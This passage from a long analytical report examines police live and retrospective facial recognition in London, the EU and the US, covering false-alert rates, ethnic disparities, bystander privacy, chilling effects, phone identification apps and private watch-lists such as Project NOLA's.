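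No law fixes the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, South Wales Police usually use 0.62, and Chiswick suggested that forces could go lower in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. There is a strong case for this when missing one person could lead to deaths, but officers expecting a terrorist would then confront more bystanders.

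According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, false alerts should normally affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people scanned. That limit allows for much longer lists. At the laboratory's false-alert rate for a threshold of 0.60, a list would need about 59,000 names to reach it.

### False alerts on the street

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, according to the force's annual report. The force called its false alert rate, 0.0003% of faces scanned, "exceptionally low". As a share of alerts, the rate was 0.48%, or about one in 208. That is some 1,500 times the rate per face scanned, because only about one face in 1,500 set off an alert.

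The gap between the two rates can be much wider. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at busy London stations in 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). False alerts were the same 0.0003% of faces as on London's streets, but 100% of alerts, because the software found nobody the police were looking for. By late September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

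Most alerts in London were once false too. Big Brother Watch counted 150 false ones among the Metropolitan Police's first 175, from 2016 onwards. Mansfield reports that an earlier version of the same software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 1,000 with lists of only 2,000 to 4,000 names. At Oxford Circus, with today's list, that version would have produced roughly 240 false alerts in an afternoon. Better software and a stricter threshold have made lists of 17,000 practical.

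The group also doubts some alerts that police record as correct. Its observers have seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and it says police sometimes logged these as true matches without further checks. If any of those matches were wrong, the share of false alerts is higher than 0.48%.

In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported 12 false alerts for "last year", among more than three million faces. Holgate and Farbey had already counted 12 between 1 January and 10 October 2025, so either there were none in the last 11 weeks of the year or the force was using an older count. By mid-November 2026 the force had not posted a 2026 annual report on its website.

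The College says that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people the cameras scan and less on the length of the list. The expected number of false alerts is faces × names × p, so the two count equally in the formula. In practice the College is right about London, where list lengths hardly vary from day to day but crowds range from under 2,000 faces to 41,000. If the planned fixed cameras scanned 300,000 faces a day, they would produce about one false alert a day at last year's rate, instead of ten a year.

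### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the proportion "disturbing".

Ten false alerts are too few to measure a disparity precisely, but they can reveal a large one. Whether they do depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. That share is unknown because the software blurs and deletes the faces of passers-by, but about 13.5% of Londoners described themselves as Black in the 2021 census. Suppose the share among people scanned was 30%, more than twice as high. If false alerts were unrelated to ethnicity, eight or more of the ten people wrongly flagged would be Black about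 once in 630 times. About half of the people scanned would have to have been Black for the result to be consistent with chance by the usual statistical standard.

The police may have used a different test, perhaps comparing the eight with the ethnic mix of the watch-list. But given the crowd's likely make-up, their reply is hard to accept. The sample is also larger than it sounds, because with about 15,500 names on an average list, the year's scanning involved some 49 billion comparisons, nearly 70 times as many as in the laboratory.

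The ten cases can't show the cause. The police may have taken the cameras to places where more Black people walk past. The make-up of the list may also matter. People tend to resemble others of their own sex and ethnic group, so a list with many Black men on it gives the software more chances to mistake a Black passer-by for someone listed. Or the software may be worse at telling Black faces apart.

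The laboratory's results support the last explanation at low thresholds. At 0.56, the software wrongly flagged 22 Black volunteers, eight Asian and three white, although white people did 45% of the walking and Black people 29%. At 0.60 the numbers were too small to establish a difference, and at 0.64 there were no false alerts. Mansfield therefore judged the software equitable at 0.60 and above. But a test with no false alerts can't show whether those that occur on the street are spread evenly between ethnic groups, and the street figures suggest that they aren't.

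The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, published in March 2026, tested different software, made by Corsight, with the same volunteers and videos. This software's threshold uses a different scale, so its values can't be compared with 0.64. At a setting of 55, which some police operations have used, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watch-list and produced seven false alerts, all on three people. None of the three was white, but three people are too few to compare ethnic groups.

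At 50 there were 21 false alerts on ten people. The rate was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers, and the differences were statistically significant. Black women had the highest rate, at 2.67%.

Those rates apply to a list of 180,000 pictures. For a list of 18,000, about the length of a London list, the rate for Black women falls to roughly 1 in 375. That is worse than the College's 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting. For a list of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same software equitable at the same setting. The relative gap between Black and white people is the same for both lists, but it affects ten times as many people with the longer one.

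The Home Office has also acknowledged "identified bias" in the software that police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. According to its summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it asked the police inspectorate for an inspection.

### Do extra names cost innocent people anything?

In the 2026 case, Holgate and Farbey held that adding people with no link to the location, such as those wanted by the courts, to the watch-list meant "no more or less intrusion" on the rights of innocent people. That is true of the scan, which is the same whoever is on the list.

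A longer watch-list does put bystanders at greater risk of a false alert. Earlier in the same judgment, the judges quote the laboratory's false-alert rates, which are ten times higher for 10,000 names than for 1,000. With the same crowds and threshold, a list of 2,500 names, the limit the police announced in 2020, would have produced one or two false alerts in the year to September 2025 instead of ten. The police's policy treats being approached after an alert as an interference with private life, separate from being scanned.

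In fairness to the judges, the numbers are small. Officers did not stop four of those ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. At last year's rate, someone scanned once a week would wait about 6,000 years on average for a false alert. On the London figures, bystanders are probably safer with today's long list at a threshold of 0.64 than they would have been with a list of 2,500 at 0.60.

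Shaun Thompson's stop shows what such an average leaves out. On 23 February 2024 he walked past the cameras near London Bridge station, and the software matched him with his brother. The brother was accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson, and a court had issued a warrant for his arrest because he had allegedly breached his bail for that offence.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, according to Holgate and Farbey, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They dropped the matter after looking up his brother on the Police National Computer and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. He told the BBC that the experience had been "intimidating" and "aggressive".

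Thompson, who is Black, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols parts of London to keep young people out of violence. He told the court he worried that police would frighten innocent people into handing over personal data.

Thompson's brother was wanted by a court, so he belonged to the group the judges gave as their example of people who can be added to a watch-list without harming innocent people. Thompson told the court that he is scared of being wrongly identified again. The threshold was 0.60 on the day he was misidentified, and the increase to 0.64 may or may not be enough to tell the brothers apart.

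## What happens to people who are scanned but not sought?

Most bystanders never set off a false alert. For them, the scan itself matters, and so does the number of people the police scan for each person they find.

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces, which led to 962 arrests, or one for about every 3,270 faces. According to the force's log, its cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces between 6 January and 16 October 2026, and officers made about 1,500 arrests, or one for every 3,100 faces.

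Individual deployments vary widely around that average. At Finsbury Park on 20 August, officers made 11 arrests from 8,090 faces scanned, or one for every 735. At Leicester Square two weeks earlier, they made one arrest from 28,189. Eighteen deployments scanned about 139,000 faces in total and led to no arrests.

The recorded number of faces scanned per arrest fell from roughly 3,600 in January to June to roughly 2,500 in July to mid-October, excluding the Notting Hill Carnival, but the police may not be scanning fewer bystanders for each arrest. The log lists 31,360 faces and 22 alerts for a deployment at Wood Green in March, and 4,324 faces and 15 alerts for one of similar length there in September. A crowd 86% smaller would be unlikely to produce two-thirds as many alerts. The force more likely changed how it estimates the number of faces, at least at some sites.

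### The Notting Hill Carnival

The Carnival is a Caribbean street festival held in west London every August. In 2026 the police ran cameras at the same four sites on both days, 30 and 31 August. The table combines the two days' figures from the Metropolitan Police log.

| Site | Hours | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington Park Road | 16.2 | 106,516 | 47 | 2,270 |
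| Kilburn Lane | 18.8 | 76,648 | 48 | 1,600 |
| Bishops Bridge Road | 17.7 | 61,017 | 17 | 3,590 |
| Queensway | 18.7 | 48,566 | 17 | 2,860 |
| All four | 71.4 | 292,747 | 129 | 2,270 |

The police scanned fewer people for each arrest at the Carnival than they usually do. The cameras raised 221 alerts. One was false, and officers took no action on 76.

IBTimes UK's *Notting Hill Carnival Sees 636 Arrests With Drugs, Sex Offences and Assaults* (2026) reports that police made a fifth more arrests than in 2025 and attributes 121 of the 636 to facial recognition. That is eight fewer than in the log, probably because the article used an early count. On either figure, the cameras led to about one arrest in five. Serious violence fell, but two days at one festival is too little evidence to tell whether the cameras contributed.

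Before the event, Stanisland Magazine's *Notting Hill Carnival* (2026) reported that the police would place cameras both at the Carnival and on the routes into it. Even so, most visitors were not scanned, judging by the magazine's attendance figure of more than a million. The cameras would have scanned fewer than three in ten even if every scan had been of a different visitor. The true share must be lower, because some people came on both days or passed two sites, and others were only on their way home.

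Visitors would have found it harder to make sure they weren't scanned. The cameras were on Kilburn Lane, north of the Carnival, and on Queensway and Bishops Bridge Road, to the east, so someone who walked in from Shepherd's Bush, to the west, could probably have avoided all three. But to plan that route, they would have had to know beforehand where the cameras would be.

### What becomes of a bystander's data

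If a woman who was not on the watch-list walked down Queensway to the Carnival, the software deleted her template at once and blurred her face on the operator's screen. But the police may keep the video for up to 31 days, and longer in some cases.

A recording of her in Queensway may therefore exist for a month, without a name or template attached. Holgate and Farbey do not say whether the software also blurs the stored copy. If it doesn't, an officer with a reason to look for her could still run a retrospective search on the recording.

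Bystanders whom the software mistakes for someone else may have to stop and talk to an officer, and they may get no record of it. Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) reports that the Mayor of London has confirmed police need not make a record when they stop and speak to someone. Garbett had asked whether people could have one, for example to explain to an employer why they were late.

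Garbett also counts 925 people whom the police stopped after an alert in 2025 but took no further action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. Hardly any of the 925 can have been bystanders, since the force recorded only about a dozen false alerts that year. Most were presumably people under court orders who were keeping to the terms. Their grievance is different from a bystander's, because the police had chosen to look for them.

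### Does it matter how many people the police scan?

Police do not interfere with people's private lives merely by photographing them in a public place. The Divisional Court held in Bridges that live facial recognition goes further, because the software extracts information unique to each person and compares it with that of people on a watch-list.

Quick deletion helps the police at the next stage, when a court asks whether the benefit justifies the interference. At that stage, the Court of Appeal called the effect on Bridges negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of people scanned.

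This argument has some merit. Article 8 gives rights to individuals, so if no single passer-by has lost anything that matters, it is hard to say whose rights the police have breached. If lawfulness depended only on the number of people scanned, a camera that was harmless in a village could become unlawful on Oxford Street because more people walk there.

Courts and police count the benefits of scanning by adding up all the people the cameras help to find. The Court of Appeal weighed the effect on one person against the benefit to everyone, a comparison that justifies nearly any deployment. One arrest would outweigh one negligible effect whether the cameras had scanned a thousand people or a million.

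To compare the two fairly, a court could weigh 3,270 slight intrusions against one arrest, or one slight intrusion against 1/3,270 of an arrest. Many people would still accept that many intrusions, certainly to arrest a man wanted for rape, but perhaps not to arrest one who missed a hearing about a stolen bicycle. The ruling gives a court no reason to consider whether the arrest justifies the total intrusion.

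The Metropolitan Police's policy is stricter than the Court of Appeal on this point, because it makes a deployment harder to justify the more people it affects. When Squires argued in 2026 that the effect on so many innocent people was critical, Holgate and Farbey pointed to this provision as an answer to concerns about "sheer numbers". However, the passages they quote set no numerical limit on how many people a deployment may affect.

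Campaigners also argue that live facial recognition harms the city as a whole, beyond the sum of small harms to individuals. Jasleen Chaggar, speaking for Big Brother Watch (2025), said that it risked making London "feel like an open prison". If people come to expect a check wherever they go, they may behave differently even on streets without cameras, and deleting their templates doesn't restore the earlier feeling of being unobserved.

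The judges said in 2026 that the police have no interest in passers-by. This should reassure people who fear being singled out, but it is less reassuring for those who dislike being checked at all.

The strength of the campaigners' argument depends on how often people are scanned. At the 2026 rate, the cameras scan as many faces in 18 months as London has inhabitants, though regular shoppers in Croydon pass them far more often than that and many Londoners never do. That is far from an open prison. But if the fixed cameras planned for the West End and elsewhere scanned 300,000 faces a day, the police would reach that total every month, and the argument would be much harder to dismiss.

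### Who stays away?

Lawyers speak of a "chilling effect" when a measure discourages people from doing something they have a right to do. Silkie Carlo told the High Court that she belonged to a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation in 2023, and that she decided not to go after the police announced they would use live facial recognition there. She said she also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because she fears the cameras will scan her.

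There is no reason to doubt her, and the Metropolitan Police did not dispute that she had standing to sue over the effect on her rights. But she has campaigned against the technology for years and knows more than almost anyone about where the police use it. Her evidence shows that the cameras deter some people, but not how many.

In a later statement, Carlo described officers stopping people because they had covered their faces. The most recent case she remembered was near London Bridge in February 2024, when she asked an officer why he had tried to stop a passer-by. She said he accepted that people may lawfully cover their faces, but called it "suspicious activity" that entitled him to ask questions.

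Lindsey Chiswick, for the police, dismissed the concern that protesters might face identity checks for wearing masks. The judges excluded Carlo's statement, so no court has tested it. If the statement is accurate, a bystander who avoids a scan in the simplest lawful way may attract more police attention than one who walks past the cameras.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that responsible use of the technology can help tackle crime, but wants the police to meet a higher standard of justification at protests. The Metropolitan Police's policy does not go that far, though it instructs authorising officers to consider whether cameras would deter people from taking part. Outsiders can't find out how often this concern has led officers not to use the cameras. When asked why it had not used them at a large march in central London, the force replied that the policy doesn't require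 a record of a decision not to deploy. The log shows that on 16 May 2026, apparently at a protest at King's Cross, the cameras scanned 13,111 faces and officers made three arrests.

There is little survey evidence on deterrence. According to Garbett, a 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the Mayor, found that younger people and people from Asian, Black and Mixed ethnic groups were much more likely than others to say they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Garbett gives no percentages, the answers predate the first operational deployments, and people don't always do what they say they would. Still, the answers suggest that any deterrent effect falls unevenly, and partly on the groups that make up much of the Carnival's crowd.

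Polls of general opinion show much more support for the police. *Police Facial Recognition Audit Findings 2025* (1800 Office Solutions, 2025) reports that 63% of people in research by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, were comfortable with police use of facial recognition. Their support depended on the technology being accurate, unbiased, protective of privacy and of proven benefit.

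The two findings are compatible, because most people can approve of the cameras while a minority changes its plans to avoid them. A poll is a reasonable guide to whether Parliament should allow the technology, but not to whether it discourages protest, since the people most likely to stay away are a minority, and rights to free expression and assembly exist largely to protect minorities.

The Croydon figures allow a rough test of whether people avoid the cameras. Police scanned the same street 30 times between January and mid-October 2026. If many shoppers had begun to avoid it on those days, the number of faces per hour should have fallen, but it rose from about 5,200 in the first three months to about 5,900 afterwards. This is evidence against a large effect on shopping, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because trade varies with the season, police may have picked busier hours, and the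 estimates can be erratic, as the Wood Green figures show. It is also weak evidence about protesters, who have more reason than shoppers to worry about who is watching.

A better test would compare attendance at similar marches, some with cameras announced in advance and some without. Nobody seems to have published one.

### Children, clinics and places of worship

Some people have more to lose than others when police scan passers-by. The policy's list of "inherently sensitive" places includes clinics, hospitals, schools, care homes, places of worship, legal advice centres, polling stations and places where people meet their elected representatives, because being there reveals something about a person. The time can matter too, as people may expect more privacy at a sports ground when a members' club is using it than during a big ticketed match.

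The police can use facial recognition at any of these places if the authorising officer finds the deployment proportionate. On 7 October 2026, for example, they ran cameras outside Whitechapel station, the nearest station to the Royal London Hospital. They scanned 14,792 faces and made seven arrests. Some of the people scanned were probably on their way to a hospital appointment. The officer may well have considered them, but the log doesn't include the reasons for authorising a deployment.

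A list of sensitive places also gives little protection on ordinary streets to people whose circumstances are sensitive, such as a patient 200 metres from a clinic. By the policy's reasoning, people should expect less privacy on a busy central London street than in a quiet suburban park. That is fair when it comes to being seen, but people in a crowd usually expect that nobody will check who they are.

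The software can't leave out children, because it has to process a face before anything is known about the person. An annex to the policy gives officers guidance on children, disabled people and people undergoing gender reassignment. But nearly all the Croydon deployments were on weekdays, on a shopping street that pupils presumably use on their way home. The log gives the length of each deployment but not its start time, so outsiders can't tell which ones covered the end of the school day. No one can count the children afterwards either, because the software has deleted their templates.

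The police also put some children on watch-lists. Garbett objects to this and wants a law to ban it. Children would then no longer be stopped in the street for being on a list, but cameras would still scan their faces.

### Can people avoid the cameras?

The police should announce a deployment beforehand on their website and through channels such as social media. They may skip the announcement in urgent cases, or when it could expose a source of intelligence. On the day, there should be marked vehicles, officers who can answer questions, and signs or an equivalent outside the zone of recognition.

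Garbett, who has watched deployments outside stations, markets and shopping centres, says people there saw the sign only once they were within range. Carlo has complained that the social media announcements don't make clear where the cameras will be.

Even if both are right, the police may be keeping to their policy. The signs are meant to put people "in a position to recognise and understand" that the police are using the technology. The passages that Holgate and Farbey quote don't entitle anyone to a route that avoids the cameras. Someone who reads the sign as they leave a station with a single exit can go past the cameras, cover their face or get back on the train.

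If the police put signs further out, at the last corner where people can still choose another street, bystanders who object to being scanned could avoid it without covering their faces. A few wanted people would also read the signs and turn back, which gives the police a reason not to make avoidance too easy. But the policy lists deterring and disrupting crime among the benefits of live facial recognition, so a thief who sees a sign and goes home is a partial success, and the police would lose less than it seems.

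## Which searches fall outside limits on live scanning?

Someone who sees the police sign at a station exit and turns back avoids the live scan, but the station's CCTV has probably filmed them anyway. The police can run facial recognition on that recording later, regardless of the hours and streets they announced for live scanning. Officers can also photograph a person with a phone and run facial recognition on the picture, or act on a match that a casino or charity has made with its own cameras and watch-list.

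### Searching recordings afterwards

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* contains London's rules for searching recordings with retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Officers must fill in a form for every picture they want to search with.

The police may search for nine groups of people. The broadest is anyone they reasonably suspect of a recordable offence, which means nearly any offence that can lead to prison and some that cannot. A suspected shoplifter therefore qualifies without any of the local conditions that apply to a live watch-list. Missing people, victims, people found dead or unresponsive, and anyone with important information about a case also qualify.

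The rules are stricter about when a search is justified. Officers must first have tried less intrusive methods, such as showing the picture to local colleagues, or have concluded that those methods would not work. Officers may not routinely repeat a search against the same photographs without a new reason.

The "Unsolved Crime Cache" is exempt from that rule. When a search fails to identify someone, the police can keep the picture there, and the software also compares it with pictures of later suspects. A face from a robbery in March could appear in the results of a June search for a suspected bicycle thief. Staff must review the stored pictures every three, six or nine months, depending on the type of offence.

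The Metropolitan Police's own system searches only one standing collection, the force's custody photographs, which include people who were never charged. According to the force's website, the system covers only some of these photographs for now.

Police can also gather images connected with a case into a temporary library and search it for one person's face. Suppose someone throws a firework at an officer during a march. A superintendent could approve a library of images from the march for up to 31 days at first, with reviews at least every six months after that. Detectives could search it for the suspect, even if they already knew his name. They could not use it to find out which campaigners had attended, because that would go beyond the purpose the superintendent approved.

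To make the library searchable, however, the software must compute a template for each face in it. Everyone in those images is in much the same position as a bystander at a live deployment, except that their templates can be kept for weeks. The force's policy warns decision-makers that such searches may discourage people from joining lawful protests.

In October 2023 the policing minister wrote to all chief constables encouraging them to double their searches of the Police National Database, according to a government document published by the UK Parliament. Figures reported by the *Guardian* in 2025 suggest that searches nearly doubled, to about 250,000 in 2024, or almost 700 a day.

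The collections that police search can also grow. Campaigners quoted in Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* say the Home Office has allowed police to search passport and immigration photographs without telling Parliament or the public. The campaigners count about 58 million passport pictures and 92 million from immigration and visa records, compared with an estimated 20 million in the Police National Database. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International want the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police to stop the practice.

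The Metropolitan Police's limit to custody photographs does not clearly apply when the force asks to search someone else's system. In that case, it only has to "seek to apply" its own policy as far as is viable. At a minimum, it must have a permitted purpose, a permitted person to look for and a proportionate reason, but this minimum does not include the restriction on which collections officers may search.

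### The AI Act's rules for recordings

The EU AI Act bans most live scanning by police, but it permits searches of recordings and classes the systems that run them as high-risk. The conditions for these searches, in Article 26(10), are looser on nearly every point than those for live scanning.

| | Live search for a suspect (Article 5) | Search of a recording (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Police need a law that lifts the ban | The Act does not require one |
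| Offence | A listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | Before the search, or requested within 24 hours in an urgent case | Requested before the search or within 48 hours, urgent or not |
| Place and time | Only the area and period strictly necessary | No separate limit, but the search must be strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence |
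| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

Police do not need approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect if objective and verifiable facts link that person directly to the offence. If a shop camera films a man stabbing a cashier, for example, detectives can search for his name without asking a judge. They need approval mainly when they already know whom they want and look for that person in other recordings. This distinction makes some sense, because following a known man through a week of footage reveals far more about his life than putting a name to one picture.

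In the Commission's example, police may not look for the burglar by scanning a neighbourhood live for a weekend. But Article 26(10) allows them to search, on Monday, footage that ordinary cameras recorded on the same streets that weekend. They could have a judge's approval by Wednesday. The software would process the same passers-by as in the banned search, only later.

If police wait to run the search, they lose the chance to stop the burglar in the street. Passers-by gain something from the delay, since no officer will approach them because of an alert a few seconds old. But the delay does not reduce the number of faces scanned.

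Article 26(10) also forbids searching recordings "in an untargeted way", without any link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or a particular missing person. Police could not run everyone in a station's recordings against a database just to see who had been there. Whether they could search the recordings for everyone with an outstanding warrant is less clear, since each of those people is linked to an offence. They probably could not, because each use must serve the investigation of a specific offence, and a general search for wanted people would not do that.

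None of this applies until December 2027. Until then, older data-protection rules allow police in the EU to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. A related ban in Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV.

### A phone and a million photographs

In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police gave 100 officers an app that compares a phone photo with about a million custody images. The trial will last six months, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Independent*. Officers must explain why they are taking the photo but do not need the person's consent, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software.

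According to its website, the force limits the trial to trained users in frontline and custody roles. They may use the app to help identify someone "for a law enforcement purpose", or to judge whether a person they have arrested or detained is a danger to themselves or others. The first purpose, as summarised there, is very broad, so its limits depend largely on the force's detailed policy. The website mentions no restriction to particular places.

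At a live deployment, the police limit the list but scan everyone who passes. With the phone, an officer picks one person, and the software compares that face with an archive about 55 times the size of a London watch-list. Nobody has to decide that the people in the archive are wanted or might be nearby. A man whom police arrested and released years ago could be in it if the force still has his picture.

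The size of the archive also affects accuracy. At the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for live cameras at a threshold of 0.60, a search of a million pictures would wrongly match about one in 59 people who were not in the archive, compared with about one in 3,300 for a watch-list of 18,000. The true rate for the app could be much lower, because a photograph taken at arm's length is clearer than a frame from a crowd and the force may use a stricter threshold. The officer can also compare the match with the person and ask questions. Still, a search this large needs a much stricter threshold than a live camera van does to keep the risk of a false match equally low for the person scanned.

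The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* presents the app that police already use in South Wales and Gwent as a way to check someone's identity without arresting them and taking them into custody. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that the technology could turn people into "walking ID cards", because people generally don't have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law.

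Each side is right in some cases. A photograph is less intrusive for someone whom officers would otherwise drive to a police station to identify, but much more intrusive for someone who was entitled to withhold their name and would have walked away. A trial is a good time to record how often officers would otherwise have made an arrest, which would show which case is more typical.

Another problem is that officers choose whom to photograph, which live cameras avoid by scanning everyone. Big Brother Watch found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the uses of the app in South Wales but 7% of the population. On those figures, police scanned them at roughly four times the rate of everyone else. This doesn't settle whether officers chose unfairly, since the people police have reason to stop may differ from the area's residents. To find out, one would have to compare the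 scans with all the occasions when officers doubted someone's identity.

CaraComp quoted Liberty's advocacy director as saying the London trial "combines all of the problems of stop-and-search with those of facial recognition". Computer Weekly reported that Sadiq Khan had told the London Assembly he would expect the force to consult the London Policing Ethics Panel, among others, before deploying such an app.

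The method is spreading outside London too. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that Merseyside Police had it on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area in November, presumably 2025, and that West Yorkshire Police planned to introduce it in 2026. Merseyside allows it only when officers have exhausted other reasonable ways of identifying someone. That is a real limit if officers must record what they tried first. Each force decides whether to use the app.

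### Lists that private operators keep

When a private operator runs the cameras, it also decides who goes on the watch-list, and its reasons may have little to do with crime.

In September 2023, facial recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a truck driver named Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. According to Killinger's lawsuit, staff told a police officer that the match was 100%. The officer arrested him for trespassing even though he had identification in his own name. He spent hours in custody before his fingerprints confirmed his identity.

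Falling asleep in a casino would not put anyone on a police watch-list in London, and no judge in the EU could authorise a live search for it. Yet the casino's match had the same effect as a police alert, because an officer acted on it. The casino had decided who was worth looking for, which is the decision a watch-list policy is supposed to control.

New Orleans police received live facial recognition alerts despite a 2022 ordinance that allowed them to use the technology only to look for specific suspects in violent crime investigations, not for general surveillance. The ordinance required them to send a still picture to trained examiners at a state centre for each search and to report their searches to the city council.

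In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that police had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former police officer. Project NOLA ran more than 200 cameras with facial recognition and compared passers-by with its own list of wanted people. When the software found a match, an app sent the name and location to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people whom police charged only with non-violent offences.

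These alerts bypassed every safeguard in the ordinance. Police did not start from a suspect, no examiner at the state centre looked at the picture, and the council received no report. The alerts came automatically to officers' phones from a network set up for the purpose. It would therefore be a weak defence for police to say that the ordinance governed only their own use of the technology and that they were just receiving tips, as they would from a shopkeeper who recognised a face on a poster.

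In April 2025, before the newspaper published its story, police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had the automatic alerts paused until the force could establish whether they complied with the law. The cameras stayed up. In May, after ten men escaped from the city's jail, Project NOLA spotted escapees in the French Quarter and told the police. Supporters of the network could reasonably cite this as the best case for it. That summer the city council debated an ordinance to permit live alerts.

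In the EU, whether the limits covered the same arrangement would depend on whom the non-profit was working for. The Commission gives the examples of a shopping mall that scans for itself and another that scans for the police. An organisation that scans the streets unasked and then offers its matches to the police fits neither clearly. If the police supplied the names or the app, a court would probably treat the scanning as theirs.

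### What an officer may do with a match

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky denied qualified immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of a facial recognition match. Qualified immunity protects American officials from paying damages unless they have violated a clearly established right. The judge held that arrests on unverified matches violate the Constitution. This account comes from Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), which summarises a report by Digital Today.

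The refusal allows the man's claim to go ahead, and a trial judge's decision does not bind courts elsewhere. But the refusal gives police officers a reason to check a match before acting on it, because they may have to answer for the arrest themselves. The Reno officer had contrary evidence in his hands, Killinger's identification, and a rule like this would have obliged him to take it seriously.

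The Metropolitan Police's policy on retrospective search takes nearly the same position. Officers must treat a match as an intelligence lead, not as confirmation of identity, and the policy suggests steps short of arrest, such as checking police records and making local inquiries. But it also allows an officer who receives a plausible match to consider whether the match gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, which an arrest in England requires. An officer could decide that it does without making any further inquiries.

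If the software picks the most similar face out of a million, it will tend to find someone who looks like the culprit. A witness who then picks the same man out of a set of photographs may be weaker corroboration than it seems, because the resemblance that misled the software can mislead the witness too. Evidence that does not depend on his face, such as a phone record or a receipt from another town, is a much better check.

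The Kentucky ruling also does not limit the search itself. A detective who corroborates every match may still search any recording against any collection the law allows, and a casino may still put anyone on its watch-list.

### Are these searches narrower than live scanning?

Police have a good argument for leaving these searches outside the limits. A retrospective search usually starts from one offence and one face, so it doesn't need a perimeter or a time limit to protect a crowd. A search for the man who stabbed the cashier creates a template for him but not for the customers behind him. The phone app starts from one person in front of one officer. If each of the 100 London officers used it five times a week, they would run about 13,000 searches in six months, less than a third of the number of faces the cameras at Oxford Circus scanned in one February afternoon.

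This reply is convincing as far as people in the street are concerned. Someone who objects mainly to the scanning of bystanders should prefer a search for one suspect to a live scanning van on the high street, even though the van is subject to more rules about time and place.

The reply is weaker when police search footage for a particular face, because the software must process everyone the camera filmed. It fails for New Orleans, where Project NOLA's cameras scanned passers-by continuously. Both cases involve searching for specific people, but so does live deployment.

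It also leaves out the people in the archive. In a search that starts from one face, they are in the position of bystanders, since the software compares the suspect with each of them and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the case. The Metropolitan Police accept that putting someone's picture in a searchable collection engages that person's right to private life. Most people in the archive do not notice the search, like most passers-by at a live deployment.

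These people also risk a false match. A passer-by wrongly flagged by a live camera can usually clear up the mistake in a few minutes, because officers are there to compare the faces. Someone whose custody photograph resembles a suspect's face may first hear of it when detectives come to the door, perhaps weeks later, and may struggle to remember where they were on the day of the crime. Retrospective searches of passport photographs would extend that risk to most of the population, including people unknown to the police.

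## Can the permitted uses widen once the cameras are in place?

A watch-list is a file, so officials can change whom the cameras look for without altering the cameras. They can add a category of people, list people for less serious offences, or turn something people already do, such as joining a march, into an offence. Passers-by would not notice, because the van, software and scan stay the same.

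English courts are unlikely to resist the first kind of change. Holgate and Farbey held that adding names to a watch-list does not increase the intrusion on innocent people, and the same reasoning applies to each new category of names. The expected benefit grows with the list while the intrusion on bystanders stays the same, so a deployment that would look disproportionate with 100 names may look reasonable with 10,000.

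Some categories can widen without any amendment. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) allows officers to put people on a watch-list if they are suspected of offences that are a local community priority, and those priorities can change from year to year.

It is sensible for a force to start with a short watch-list, test it and then add people who may be about to harm themselves. British Transport Police (2026) left missing people off their watch-lists when their pilot began in February and planned to reconsider later. The harder cases are those where later categories have a weaker justification than the first.

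### Immigration enforcement in Britain

Ferries from Dublin dock at Holyhead, in north Wales. Passengers go through no routine immigration control because Britain and Ireland form a common travel area, so someone whom Britain has deported may try to return that way. In October 2025 Immigration Enforcement issued a policy for a "time-limited" trial of facial recognition at a port, in which officers could look only for people returning in breach of a deportation order. The Home Office and the South Wales and Greater Manchester police forces supplied the equipment and staff.

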